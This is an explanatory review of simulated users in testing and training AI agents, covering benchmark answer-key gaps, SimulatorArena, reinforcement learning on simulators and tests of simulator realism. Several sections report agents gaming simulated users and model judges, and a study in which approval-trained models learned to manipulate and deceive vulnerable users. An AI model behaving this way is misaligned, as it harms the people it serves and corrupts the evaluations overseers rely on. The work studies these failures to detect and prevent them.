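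Cao counted such gaps in 7 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on these tasks and 64.5% on the others, while Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded in 42.9% and 48.3%. Removing the seven tasks would widen GPT-5's lead from 12.5 to 16.2 points, so the errors don't cancel out when the two agents are compared. This evidence is limited because seven tasks are few and Cao confirmed gaps only on tasks with at least one failed run, which somewhat lowers the success rate on the affected tasks.

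Later versions fixed many faults. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of τ²-bench's simulated users, which found that some ended conversations too early. A database check would usually count this against the agent. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits outside audits, especially one from Amazon, for corrections to expected actions, ambiguous tasks and grading criteria.

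According to Cao, τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with gaps. For those seven, it changed the answer keys or the simulated users' instructions but not the policy. As a result, one task now permits the upgrade workaround and another forbids it. Anyone who writes a new task about basic economy tickets will again have to decide whether the workaround is allowed. Adding one sentence to the policy could settle the question.

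### Tutors and writing assistants

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simulated user and a separate grader could together reproduce people's ratings. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, to solve a maths problem or write a document. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Those solving a problem also submitted an answer, and those writing a document also rated the finished text.

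GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the interaction on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement as follows:

1. Standardise the human ratings, so that strict and generous raters count alike.
2. Average the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of the nine assistants with three difficulty levels or three types of document.
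3. Rank the groups by human rating and again by simulated rating, and compare the two rankings using Spearman's ρ.

If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is 27. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

A simulated user with no profile of the person it was playing reached a ρ of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, a group's two ranks then typically differed by about five places instead of seven. The best tutoring profile described how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. The best writing profile also covered background knowledge, writing style and preferences for the document.

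Detailed profiles may not explain all of the improvement. For writing, telling the simulated user to keep its messages within the person's range of lengths was enough alone to raise ρ to 0.71, as much as the full profile did. The profiles may also reveal how good the assistant was, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to reproduce, and they include how the person expressed frustration or enthusiasm. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation from which to extract a profile.

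The experiment also roughly separates the grader's errors from the simulated user's. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, ρ was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. When simulated users also replaced the people, ρ fell to 0.77 and 0.70, so for writing the simulated user appears to have caused more of the disagreement than the grader did.

Agreement was much weaker for individual conversations, with a ρ of 0.36 for tutoring and 0.33 for writing using the same profiles. No simulator could do very well here, because people also disagree with each other. Among 34 pairs of participants who took the same problem to the same tutor, 56% gave ratings more than a point apart, and in 35% only one participant reached the right answer.

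The simulated students also matched the real ones only moderately in whether they solved the problem. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.76 for right answers and 0.58 for wrong ones, an average of 0.67.

ρ was only 0.37 for the overall ranking of the nine writing assistants. But people's average ratings for seven of them were between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven may have been largely due to chance. The Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the differences, was 0.93, probably because the two Phi-3 models were clearly worse than the rest. The simulation could identify a bad writing assistant but not rank the good ones.

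Neither correlation shows whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. As a tutor, GPT-4o mini had an average rating of 7.56 with real people and 8.56 with simulated students in a later test by Dou and colleagues, which used a different selection of problems.

### Choosing a grader for the claim

An airline needs the fixed check to claim that its agent makes only permitted changes. It should first audit the answer keys, accept every outcome that the policy allows and find out what a silent agent would score. For requests that the agent should refuse, it also needs a person or a model to read the replies, because the database stays unchanged whether the agent explains the refusal, says nothing or makes a false promise.

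A claim that customers are satisfied requires ratings from customers. A separate model can help find clearly worse assistants if its ratings have agreed with people's on the same kind of task. It can't show that one good writing assistant is a few tenths of a point better than another, and its average rating shouldn't be used as a satisfaction rate.

The simulated user's own rating is useful for narrower questions that depend on its private instruction. For example, Mei Davis wanted to hear how much each option would save her, and the simulated user can report whether the agent told her. Its rating can't support claims about policy or about how annoyed a real customer would have been.

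If a company cares about both customer satisfaction and policy compliance, it should report a separate score for each. Otherwise, an agent that pleases customers by issuing refunds the policy forbids could get the same combined score as one that follows the policy and disappoints them.

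## What happens when agents are trained on simulated users

Training changes an agent in whatever way raises its reward. If a habit earns reward only because the simulated user reacts to it wrongly, training makes that habit more common, and an error that hardly affected the first test can come to dominate the score. Testing alone doesn't change the agent, so an error in the simulated user makes only that one score wrong.

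### How training amplifies a simulator's errors

Most of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each conversation i receives a reward R_i. Its advantage is:

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the agent's messages more likely if they come from conversations with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. Reward counts the same whether the agent earned it by serving the user well or through a habit that works only on the simulator.

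Suppose an agent offers travel vouchers and occasionally pressures users by saying the offer is about to expire. Real and simulated users both accept 70% of offers made without this pressure. With it, real users accept 40% and simulated users accept 95%.

| Offers made under pressure | Simulated acceptance | Real acceptance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before training) | 70.5% | 69.4% | 1.1 points |
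| 50% | 82.5% | 55% | 27.5 points |
| 100% (after training) | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

A team that compared the simulator with real users before training would find an error of about one point and would probably approve the simulator. The simulator's reactions stay the same during training, but the agent moves to the one situation where they are badly wrong. Chen's simulated parents deliberated far more often than real parents after a sales pitch, and training could amplify that error in the same way.

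### The quick student and the open patient

Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, argue that reinforcement learning pushes an agent to exploit every unrealistic feature of a simulated user. They expect that an agent trained long enough will find any message that coerces the simulator into cooperating, even if no person would respond that way.

Their examples also show how an agent can fail to learn a skill. A language model told to play a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, even one that would confuse a real beginner. It may also correct the tutor's mistakes and can go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. If every attempt by the tutor ends with a student who understands, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't teach the tutor to favor good explanations over bad ones.

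Lin and Tomlin's second example is a patient. Real patients hold back information or don't realise that it matters, so a good doctor has to ask the right questions. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, some participants left out necessary information. A simulated patient, however, has all the symptoms in its prompt and readily lists them, so an agent trained to play the doctor doesn't need to learn to ask. Developers can tell the simulator not to reveal a symptom unless asked, but Lin and Tomlin doubt that writing such rules by hand will scale.

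Their essay reports no experiment, but a training log offers some support. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write Python functions from incomplete specifications, with a simulated user who knew the missing details. When a settings change made the user volunteer facts more often, a measure of success rose and the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26%. This happened during a single training run, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

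### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues tested directly how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on four simulated users and kept everything else the same. All four simulators used the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three were role-playing simulators, and the fourth was trained on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

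Each practice conversation had up to five user messages. Two other language models then read the whole conversation and a summary, hidden from the assistant, of what the user wanted. Each gave a score from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

To test the results with people, the researchers recruited 283 participants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic and sent at least five messages. After each message, they saw two assistants' replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The table gives each trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one, first in a benchmark with model judges and then with people.

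| Simulator used in training | First message | Win rate, model judges | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Simulated | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play | Real | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with personas | Real | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained simulator | Real | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained on basic role-play (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9%), but they preferred the one trained on the simulator fitted to real messages (54.3 to 61.8%). That assistant also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the role-play assistant (53.4 to 61.1%).

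The two simulators in the human study differed in their reactions, and the basic role-play simulator also invented the user's first message. Results on the WildBench benchmark help separate these effects. In this benchmark, the assistant writes the last reply in each of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers hadn't used in training. An assistant trained on role-play with real openings won 55.2% of comparisons against one trained on role-play with invented openings. The assistant trained with the trained simulator won 60.0% against the one trained on role-play with real openings. More realistic reactions therefore seem to help, but real openings may explain part of the preference in the human study.

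The human study also concentrated on the kind of task where the choice of simulator mattered most. On WildBench, the assistant that learned from the trained simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one that learned from the basic role-play simulator, but the two were statistically indistinguishable in maths and coding. The assistants were small, and all the conversations were in English. The researchers also trained only one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

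A larger model did little to improve the role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with Qwen3-32B, given personas and real openings, won 52.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the original 14-billion-parameter simulator, which could be chance. It won 53.3% against the assistant trained with Qwen3-14B, just outside the margin of error of 2.7 points. Size mattered more for trained simulators. The assistant from a 32-billion-parameter version won 56.8% against the assistant from the 14-billion version and 61.5% against the assistant from a 7-billion version. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, while a larger trained simulator learns more from the human messages.

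### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also had every assistant talk to every simulator. They added a second simulator that they had trained on a separate set of WildChat conversations and had not used to train any assistant. The table below gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and leaves out role-play with real openings but no personas.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on basic role-play | Trained on role-play with personas | Trained on the trained simulator |
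|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the basic role-playing simulator, the assistant trained on that simulator scores only 0.2 points below the best assistant. When tested with the second trained simulator, it scores 9.8 points below. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would think the two assistants equally good, but people preferred one of them 57% of the time.

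An unfamiliar simulator can still overstate how much an assistant has improved. The assistant trained on basic role-play scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one with both trained simulators, but people didn't prefer it. The difference in tasks may explain some of this. The two models that gave the reward in training also scored this test, so the assistant may also have learned what earns high scores from them.

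Models can learn to exploit a judge during training, much as they can exploit a simulated user. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained language models to continue conversations, with a small model as the judge. The trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and list several possible replies in parentheses. A reward based on length led to other tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a judge not used in training.

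*MIMESIS* compared an agent trained on GPT-5.5, prompted to play the user, with one trained on a simulator fitted to human conversations. The tests covered eight environments and nine simulators that were new to both agents. The agent trained on the fitted simulator scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. Suh and colleagues found the same pattern with older models and fewer simulators. The comparison didn't include the untrained agent or real users, so it doesn't show whether training on GPT-5.5 helped at all or whether people would notice the difference between the two agents.

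Prompted simulators can also produce useful agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that a mid-sized open model trained in UserRL's environments, where language models play the user, outperformed proprietary models, and that tests with people confirmed this. Suh and colleagues' result for basic role-play therefore does not always hold.

### When the simulated user is too predictable

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated user's randomness. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks like those in τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. One agent trained with the user's temperature set to 0.1, and the other with 1.0. Temperature controls how readily a language model chooses less likely words. At 0.1, the simulated user nearly always picks the most likely words, so it phrases similar replies in similar ways.

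The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster. When GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's score on shop tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply. Its score didn't fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the user. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less reward in training. With GPT-4.1, though, it stayed steady or kept improving, and it eventually did better than the other agent.

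Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". The later decline with GPT-4.1 suggests that the agent had become too specialised. Higher training reward alone would be weak evidence of this, since a predictable user is also easier to learn from. The curves don't show whether the agent had learned to extract hints from DeepSeek-V3.2 or had only adapted to that model's phrasing. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the size of the decline with real customers is unknown.

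The reward came from comparing databases, with no model judging the conversation. An accurate check of the outcome therefore doesn't prevent this problem, because the agent can reach the correct final database through a conversation that would go wrong with a different user.

In LOGIGEN's main result, the final 32-billion-parameter agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both the agent's training and its test, while GPT-4.1 played the user for GPT-5. The researchers trained the agent with the more varied setting, which held up better in their experiment, but part of the score may still reflect familiarity with the simulator.

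### Changing the simulator before or during training

One remedy is to fit the simulator to recorded conversations before the agent trains on it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, do this as follows:

1. Collect conversations about tasks with known answers, such as maths problems or documents to edit.
2. Adjust the simulator's weights to make the recorded user messages more likely, given the task, the correct answer and the conversation so far.
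3. Freeze the simulator, so that it no longer changes.
4. Have the agent hold complete conversations with it, and reward only the agent's final output, by comparing it with the correct answer.
5. Update the agent with GRPO, and repeat from step 4.

They compared this with training on fixed conversation histories and training on a prompted simulator that used the same underlying model. For document editing, the score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text and has a maximum of 100.

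| How the agent trained | Document editing, BLEU | Maths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fitted simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In document editing, the agent trained with the prompted simulator became worse than the one with no further training, while the agent trained with the fitted simulator did not. According to Wang and colleagues, prompted simulators tend to accept wrong answers and give away the correct one. They also state that interactive training consistently beats training on fixed histories, but it didn't with the prompted simulator in document editing. The fitted simulator's advantage in maths is less certain, because the 2.2-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.4 points across three repetitions with the prompted simulator.

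The simulator's training conversations came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model playing the user. The experiment therefore shows that fitting can remove harmful habits from a small simulator, but it does not show that the fitted simulator behaves like real people.

Another problem with freezing the simulator is that it has learned only how users respond to the agents in the recorded conversations, while the agent in training keeps changing and may start to send messages unlike any in the records. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but an agent that sees only the next turn or two may never learn that an early clarifying question helps later in the conversation. Suh and colleagues also suggest periodically collecting new conversations between people and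 the latest agent and refitting the simulator, which brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

*EAU* uses an AI coding agent to change the simulated user during training. The agent reads the training logs and can edit the simulated user's rules, the rewards and the training settings. In tests with a different simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a strict success rate of 60.0% on the programming tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method.

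However, there is little evidence that changing the simulated user caused the improvement. In the two runs whose edits Cai and colleagues describe in detail, the coding agent reversed its changes to the user or found no measurable effect. One change had led the user to reveal the reference solution. The system learns only from training logs, so it can fix an obvious leak like this one but has no data on how real users would react.

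### Manipulation that might also work on people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to maximise approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

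Average scores would hardly reveal such behaviour. If 2% of users were vulnerable and manipulation raised their chance of giving a thumbs up from 50% to 100%, the overall approval rate would rise by only one percentage point. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Real users mostly turn down the expiring voucher, but some are vulnerable to manipulation, so a simulator that includes such people may be realistic in that respect. The problem comes from using approval as the reward, and a more lifelike simulator could make the manipulation more effective. Real users' ratings wouldn't reliably expose it either, because the manipulated users may be pleased. To detect it, someone other than the user has to judge the conversations, with extra attention to vulnerable users.

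Later researchers have treated the result as a warning about rewards in general. Suh and colleagues cite it when discussing how an assistant might learn to game its judges, and they used different judges for WildBench than for training.

### How to test a trained agent

A team should keep at least one simulated user out of training and use it to test saved versions of the agent during training. In the LOGIGEN experiment, this would have shown that the agent trained with the predictable user peaked on shop tasks well before training ended. If the team chooses the version that scores highest with this simulated user, it should test that version with a different one, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

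The test should also use a different kind of simulator from the one used in training. Giving the same language model a new prompt may reveal little. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained on role-play with personas was only 1.1 points behind the best assistant when tested with the basic role-play simulator, which it had not been trained with, but 6 points behind with the second trained simulator. If a language model grades the conversations in training, a different model should grade them in the test.

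The last step is a test in which people compare the trained agent with both the untrained one and other trained agents. If the test leaves out the untrained agent, a team could pick the best of several trained agents without noticing that none is better than the original. Participants shouldn't know which agent is which. They also shouldn't have to read a full list of requirements first, since that encourages them to put everything in the first message. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an interface that gives participants the instructions, constraints and facts gradually during the conversation.

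Suh and colleagues needed at least 90 participants and 450 choices per pair of assistants to get a margin of error of about 4 points. Repeating this throughout training would be too expensive, but a team needs to do it only for the few versions that do well with unfamiliar simulators.

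## How simulated users are tested, and how the tests fail

Tests with people are too expensive to repeat for every version of an agent, so developers want to know in advance whether they can trust a simulated user. Several research groups have built tests that score the simulated user instead of the agent, usually by comparing its conversations with real ones. But a simulated user can do well on such a test and still mislead a developer. In late 2026, one group checked several of these tests by running them on simulated users with deliberate faults.

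### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the study in which 451 people replaced the simulated user in τ-bench, also introduced the User-Sim Index. The index scores a simulator from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles those people. It has six parts, and four of them count features of the user's messages:

| Part | Features |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Words per message, very short messages, polite expressions, dashes, bare acknowledgements, variation in length, repeated phrases, talking like the agent |
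| Information pattern | Share of words in the first two messages, identifiers per message, words per message, words in the opening message |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, certainty, pushback, clarifying questions, requests for information |
| Error reaction | Emotional words, accusations, changes of approach |

The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth, rating agreement, is 100 minus the average gap between the model's and people's questionnaire answers, with the gap expressed as a percentage of the scale.

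Each counted feature gets a score from the Sørensen–Dice formula, where M is the simulator's value and H is people's:

feature score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values score 100, and the score approaches 0 as one value becomes many times the other. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7.

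A part's score is the average of its feature scores, and the index is the average of the six parts. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first among the 31 simulators. With its parts in the order above, its index is:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

When the researchers compared the three groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7. Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the nearly 17-point gap between people and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models didn't necessarily do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

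The human index may be somewhat too high. People's rating agreement was 97.4, an average gap of 2.6% of the scale. The questions had three to five options, so neighbouring answers are at least 25% of the scale apart. Agreement of 97.4 would therefore require different people to give identical answers to about nine questions in ten, even though each had a separate conversation with the agent. The 97.4 was probably calculated from group averages, whereas the simulators' figures were calculated by comparing answers task by task. If people's rating agreement were 80, their index would be about 90.

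### Matching averages without understanding anything

The four behavioural parts compare averages, so they hardly depend on when a user does something. A program that adds "please" to a random 15.3% of its messages gets full marks for politeness, regardless of what the agent has just written. It could meet the targets for short messages, order numbers and expressions of doubt in the same way.

The program would score 100 on all four parts if it met every target. People compared with other people average 91.7, so the program would score as more humanlike than real people.

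A simulated user can also get a high rating agreement by always giving the same typical answer. Suppose that on a five-option question 20% of people choose the middle option, 50% the next one up and 30% the top one. A program that ignores the conversations and always chooses the second-highest option would be off by an average of 12.5% of the scale, giving it an agreement of 87.5. In the study, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rating agreement of any model, 78.3, but its overall index was only 61.8.

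A useless simulator could therefore get a high index. Suppose it averages 95 on behaviour and matches Claude 3 Haiku's 78.3 on ratings, but writes such nonsense that the agent never completes a task. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people, so the calibration error would be 63.6 points and the calibration score would be 36.4. The index would be (4 × 95 + 36.4 + 78.3) / 6, or about 82, well above DeepSeek-V3.1's 76.

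These weaknesses don't cast doubt on the differences the study found between the 31 simulators and people. But developers who choose or tune a simulator by its index may improve the counts without improving the simulated user's decisions.

Even without any tuning, the index can favour the wrong simulator for a given purpose. Of the 31 simulators, GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst calibration error (33.9 points) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best (8.1), yet GPT-3.5-turbo has the higher index (62.1 against 60.3). Calibration is only a sixth of the index, so Claude's advantage of nearly 26 points adds about 4 points to its index, and GPT-3.5-turbo's higher scores for style and other behaviour outweigh that. A developer who wants a realistic success rate should look at the calibration error and ignore the index.

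The formula also gives rare features a lot of influence. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person, the share of its messages with emotional words fell from 1.3%, the same as people's, to 0.7%. That change of six messages in a thousand lowers the feature's score from 100 to 70. The error-reaction part has only three features, so each counts for more than twice as much as one of the eight style features.

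A simulator's score also depends on the agent it talks to. Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score as a simulator rose from 51.6 to 71.6 when the agent was Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2. The ranking of the five simulators in this check stayed nearly the same, although GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places. The human conversations were still with GPT-5.2, so the check can't show how people would have written to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

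The paper cautions that the index is a summary and can't replace its components, and recommends reporting behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately. Separate reporting would expose the useless simulator's calibration error, but someone would have to examine whole conversations to find that its polite words and expressions of doubt come at random moments.

### Ten deliberate faults

Another way to check a test is to break a simulator on purpose and see whether its score falls. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. All eight researchers work at or with Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes.

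Each replay started from a real session in which a user had worked with an agent to make something, such as a web app, a game or a logo. A language model summarised the user's goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files. The simulated user had access to evidence of what the new agent had produced, and each replay lasted at most 30 user turns.

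For each normal replay, the researchers made a second one with the same session and agent but one deliberate fault:

| Fault | What changes |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | The user excuses a chosen agent's errors and praises it more warmly |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Annoyance with the original agent becomes a permanent trait of the user |
| Approving broken work | The user accepts results with errors or missing requirements |
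| Stopping early | The session ends before the user can inspect and correct the work |
| Telling all at once | Requirements that would emerge gradually move into the opening messages |
| Wrong goal | The user pursues a plausible alternative |
| Missing requirements | The profile loses its firm requirements, except any in the opening message |
| Wrong persona | The user writes in a contrasting style |
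| Doing the agent's work | The user diagnoses problems and suggests fixes |
| Wrong language | The user switches language after the opening message |

The team took some of these faults from earlier research and some from its own study of 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 replays. The rest were basic defects that any test should detect.

The researchers then applied tests adapted from three earlier projects. SimulatorArena, the tutoring and writing study by Dou and colleagues, compares simulated users' messages and ratings with those of real users. VISTA checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its description. SWE-Together recreates sessions between software developers and coding agents and checks whether the simulated developer keeps to the original task.

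A test suite counted as detecting a fault if the faulty replays scored reliably lower on at least one of its measures, meaning that the 95% interval for the drop lay above zero. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None of the three detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. SimulatorArena also missed wrong goals and missing requirements, VISTA missed missing requirements and wrong personas, and SWE-Together missed wrong goals and wrong languages.

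The combined scores of all three suites were higher for users who approved broken work. On VISTA's best measure for this fault, a group of normal users outscored a group of faulty ones only about 1% of the time. This may be because a user who approves everything has fewer opportunities to contradict its description. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring simulated users would therefore select ones that accept bad work, and an agent trained with them would be less likely to learn to fix it.

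### A suite with three levels

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues propose their own suite of tests, which separately check whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, behaves like users in general, and stays faithful to the particular user it represents.

For the ranking, a language model labels each of the user's reactions, and every agent gets a satisfaction score:

satisfaction = (accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected) / (labelled reactions + stops)

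The suite ranks the agents by this score and compares the order with a reference ranking. In the researchers' own application, the reference came from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, and the same language model labelled the reactions in them. If that model misreads certain reactions, it can distort both rankings in the same way.

The formula also counts the end of a session in the agent's favour, even if the user has given up, so an agent whose user gives up can score higher than one that finishes the job. A user who makes one correction and leaves contributes (0 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 0, while one who makes three corrections, accepts the finished work and then stops contributes (1 + 1 − 3) / 5 = −0.2.

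To compare behaviour across the whole population, the suite averages four measures:

- **Actions:** the overlap between real and simulated users in how often they do things such as reporting a bug or adding a task.
- **Dynamics:** the ratios between simulated and real users for five statistics, including message length, turns per session and how often users write code.
- **Response to errors:** how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error than at other times.
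- **Source of information:** how much of the important information comes from the user and how much from the agent.

The measure of responses to errors covers what the user does right after the agent fails, which the User-Sim Index doesn't. But a simulated user can ignore errors and still score high on it. Suppose real users react negatively 60% of the time after an error and 20% otherwise, a difference of 40 points. A simulated user who ignores errors has a difference of zero, and still scores 100 × (1 − 0.40 / 2) = 80. The information measure is much stricter. If real users supply 40% of the important information and simulated ones supply 60%, the odds differ by a factor of 2.25 and the score is 44. An average of the four measures can therefore hide the fact that a simulator ignores errors.

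Language models test each simulated user by comparing its replay of a session with the real one. They check whether the simulated user keeps the original goal, sticks to the explicit requirements, and writes and judges work as the real user did.

Such a check can catch a simulated user that abandons one of the real user's requirements. In one replay, the real user wanted a payment card as an image in "HD 8k". The simulated user's profile included this requirement, but the simulated user gave it up and approved an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a quarter of the width of an 8K image. The conversation could sound quite natural to someone who didn't know what the real user had asked for.

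Another of the paper's examples is less clear. A beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. The replay got full marks for keeping the goal under VISTA and SWE-Together, but was marked as a major departure under the new suite. However, the beginner hadn't named a topic in the opening message, and the simulated user seems to have been choosing from a different agent's suggestions, so a real person might also have chosen a different topic. Whether the simulated user had the wrong goal depends on whether the original goal was to start any channel or one about alternate history.

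### How much the perfect result means

The new suite detected all ten faults. However, the same researchers designed the suite and chose the faults, which they sorted by the three levels the suite measures. They also adapted the earlier tests, which others had developed for different kinds of sessions. A fairer comparison would use faults chosen by people who had not seen any of the suites.

Some results were closer than the detection rule suggests. With favouritism, agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04 in the new suite, which counted as a detection, and by 0.03 in SimulatorArena, which didn't because the interval included zero. A suite with many separate measures also has more chances to detect each fault.

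A second experiment gives a better idea of the scores' practical value. The researchers replaced some or all of the normal replays in a group with faulty ones and measured how well each score separated normal groups from faulty ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen normal group scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that faulty groups tend to score higher. Each cell gives the result with 25% and then 100% faulty replays. For the last three faults, the new suite's figures come only from its population measures.

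| Fault | New suite | Best of the three earlier suites | User-Sim Index, behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | 0.69, 0.99 | 0.54, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.51, 0.61 |
| Approving broken work | 0.46, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.78 | 0.48, 0.55 |
| Stopping early | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Telling all at once | 0.65, 0.96 | 0.64, 0.92 | 0.52, 0.61 |

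These figures overstate how well all four suites, the three earlier ones and the new one, detect faults, because each figure uses whichever measure worked best for that fault and share. Even so, the new suite has a clear advantage only for favouritism and for groups in which every user approves broken work. SWE-Together is far better at detecting users who stop early. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index stays close to chance throughout, even for users who tell everything at once, which its information part should detect.

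The new suite failed to detect early stopping because the normal simulated users took more turns than real people. Cutting their sessions short brought the average length closer to the real one and raised the score. Something similar may explain why the suite can't detect a group in which a quarter of users approve broken work. If the normal simulated users are too critical, a few who approve everything would make the group's average more realistic.

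Individual bad replays are harder still to pick out. The researchers set a threshold that let through 5% of the replays with faults in the user's goal, requirements, persona, role or language. At that threshold, the new suite's best measure kept only 10% of the normal replays, so a developer who started with 1,000 of each would be left with 100 normal replays and 50 faulty ones. The same measure kept 68% of real users' conversations at that threshold, but this test is easier because a measure can pass it partly by distinguishing real conversations from simulated ones, without detecting the fault.

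### Six simulators and no overall winner

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues also used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 users in 23 languages. The first three rows of the table show the team's own method with different language models. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three levels.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Behaving like users in general | Staying faithful to one user | Overall |
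|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| Profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator came first on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most accurately, but Sonnet 5 resembled users more closely, both as a group and individually. This supports Bernard and Balog's warning that the simulator most like real users may not predict scores best, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only nine agents.

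Nine agents form 36 pairs. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total. SimulatorArena's simulator had a τ of 0.67, so it put about 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. Sonnet 5 had a τ of 0.44, or about 26 right and 10 wrong. Random rankings of nine agents have a standard deviation of about 0.27 on this scale, so a difference of four pairs could easily be due to chance. The simulators also differ in method and language model, and the scores don't separate the effects of the two.

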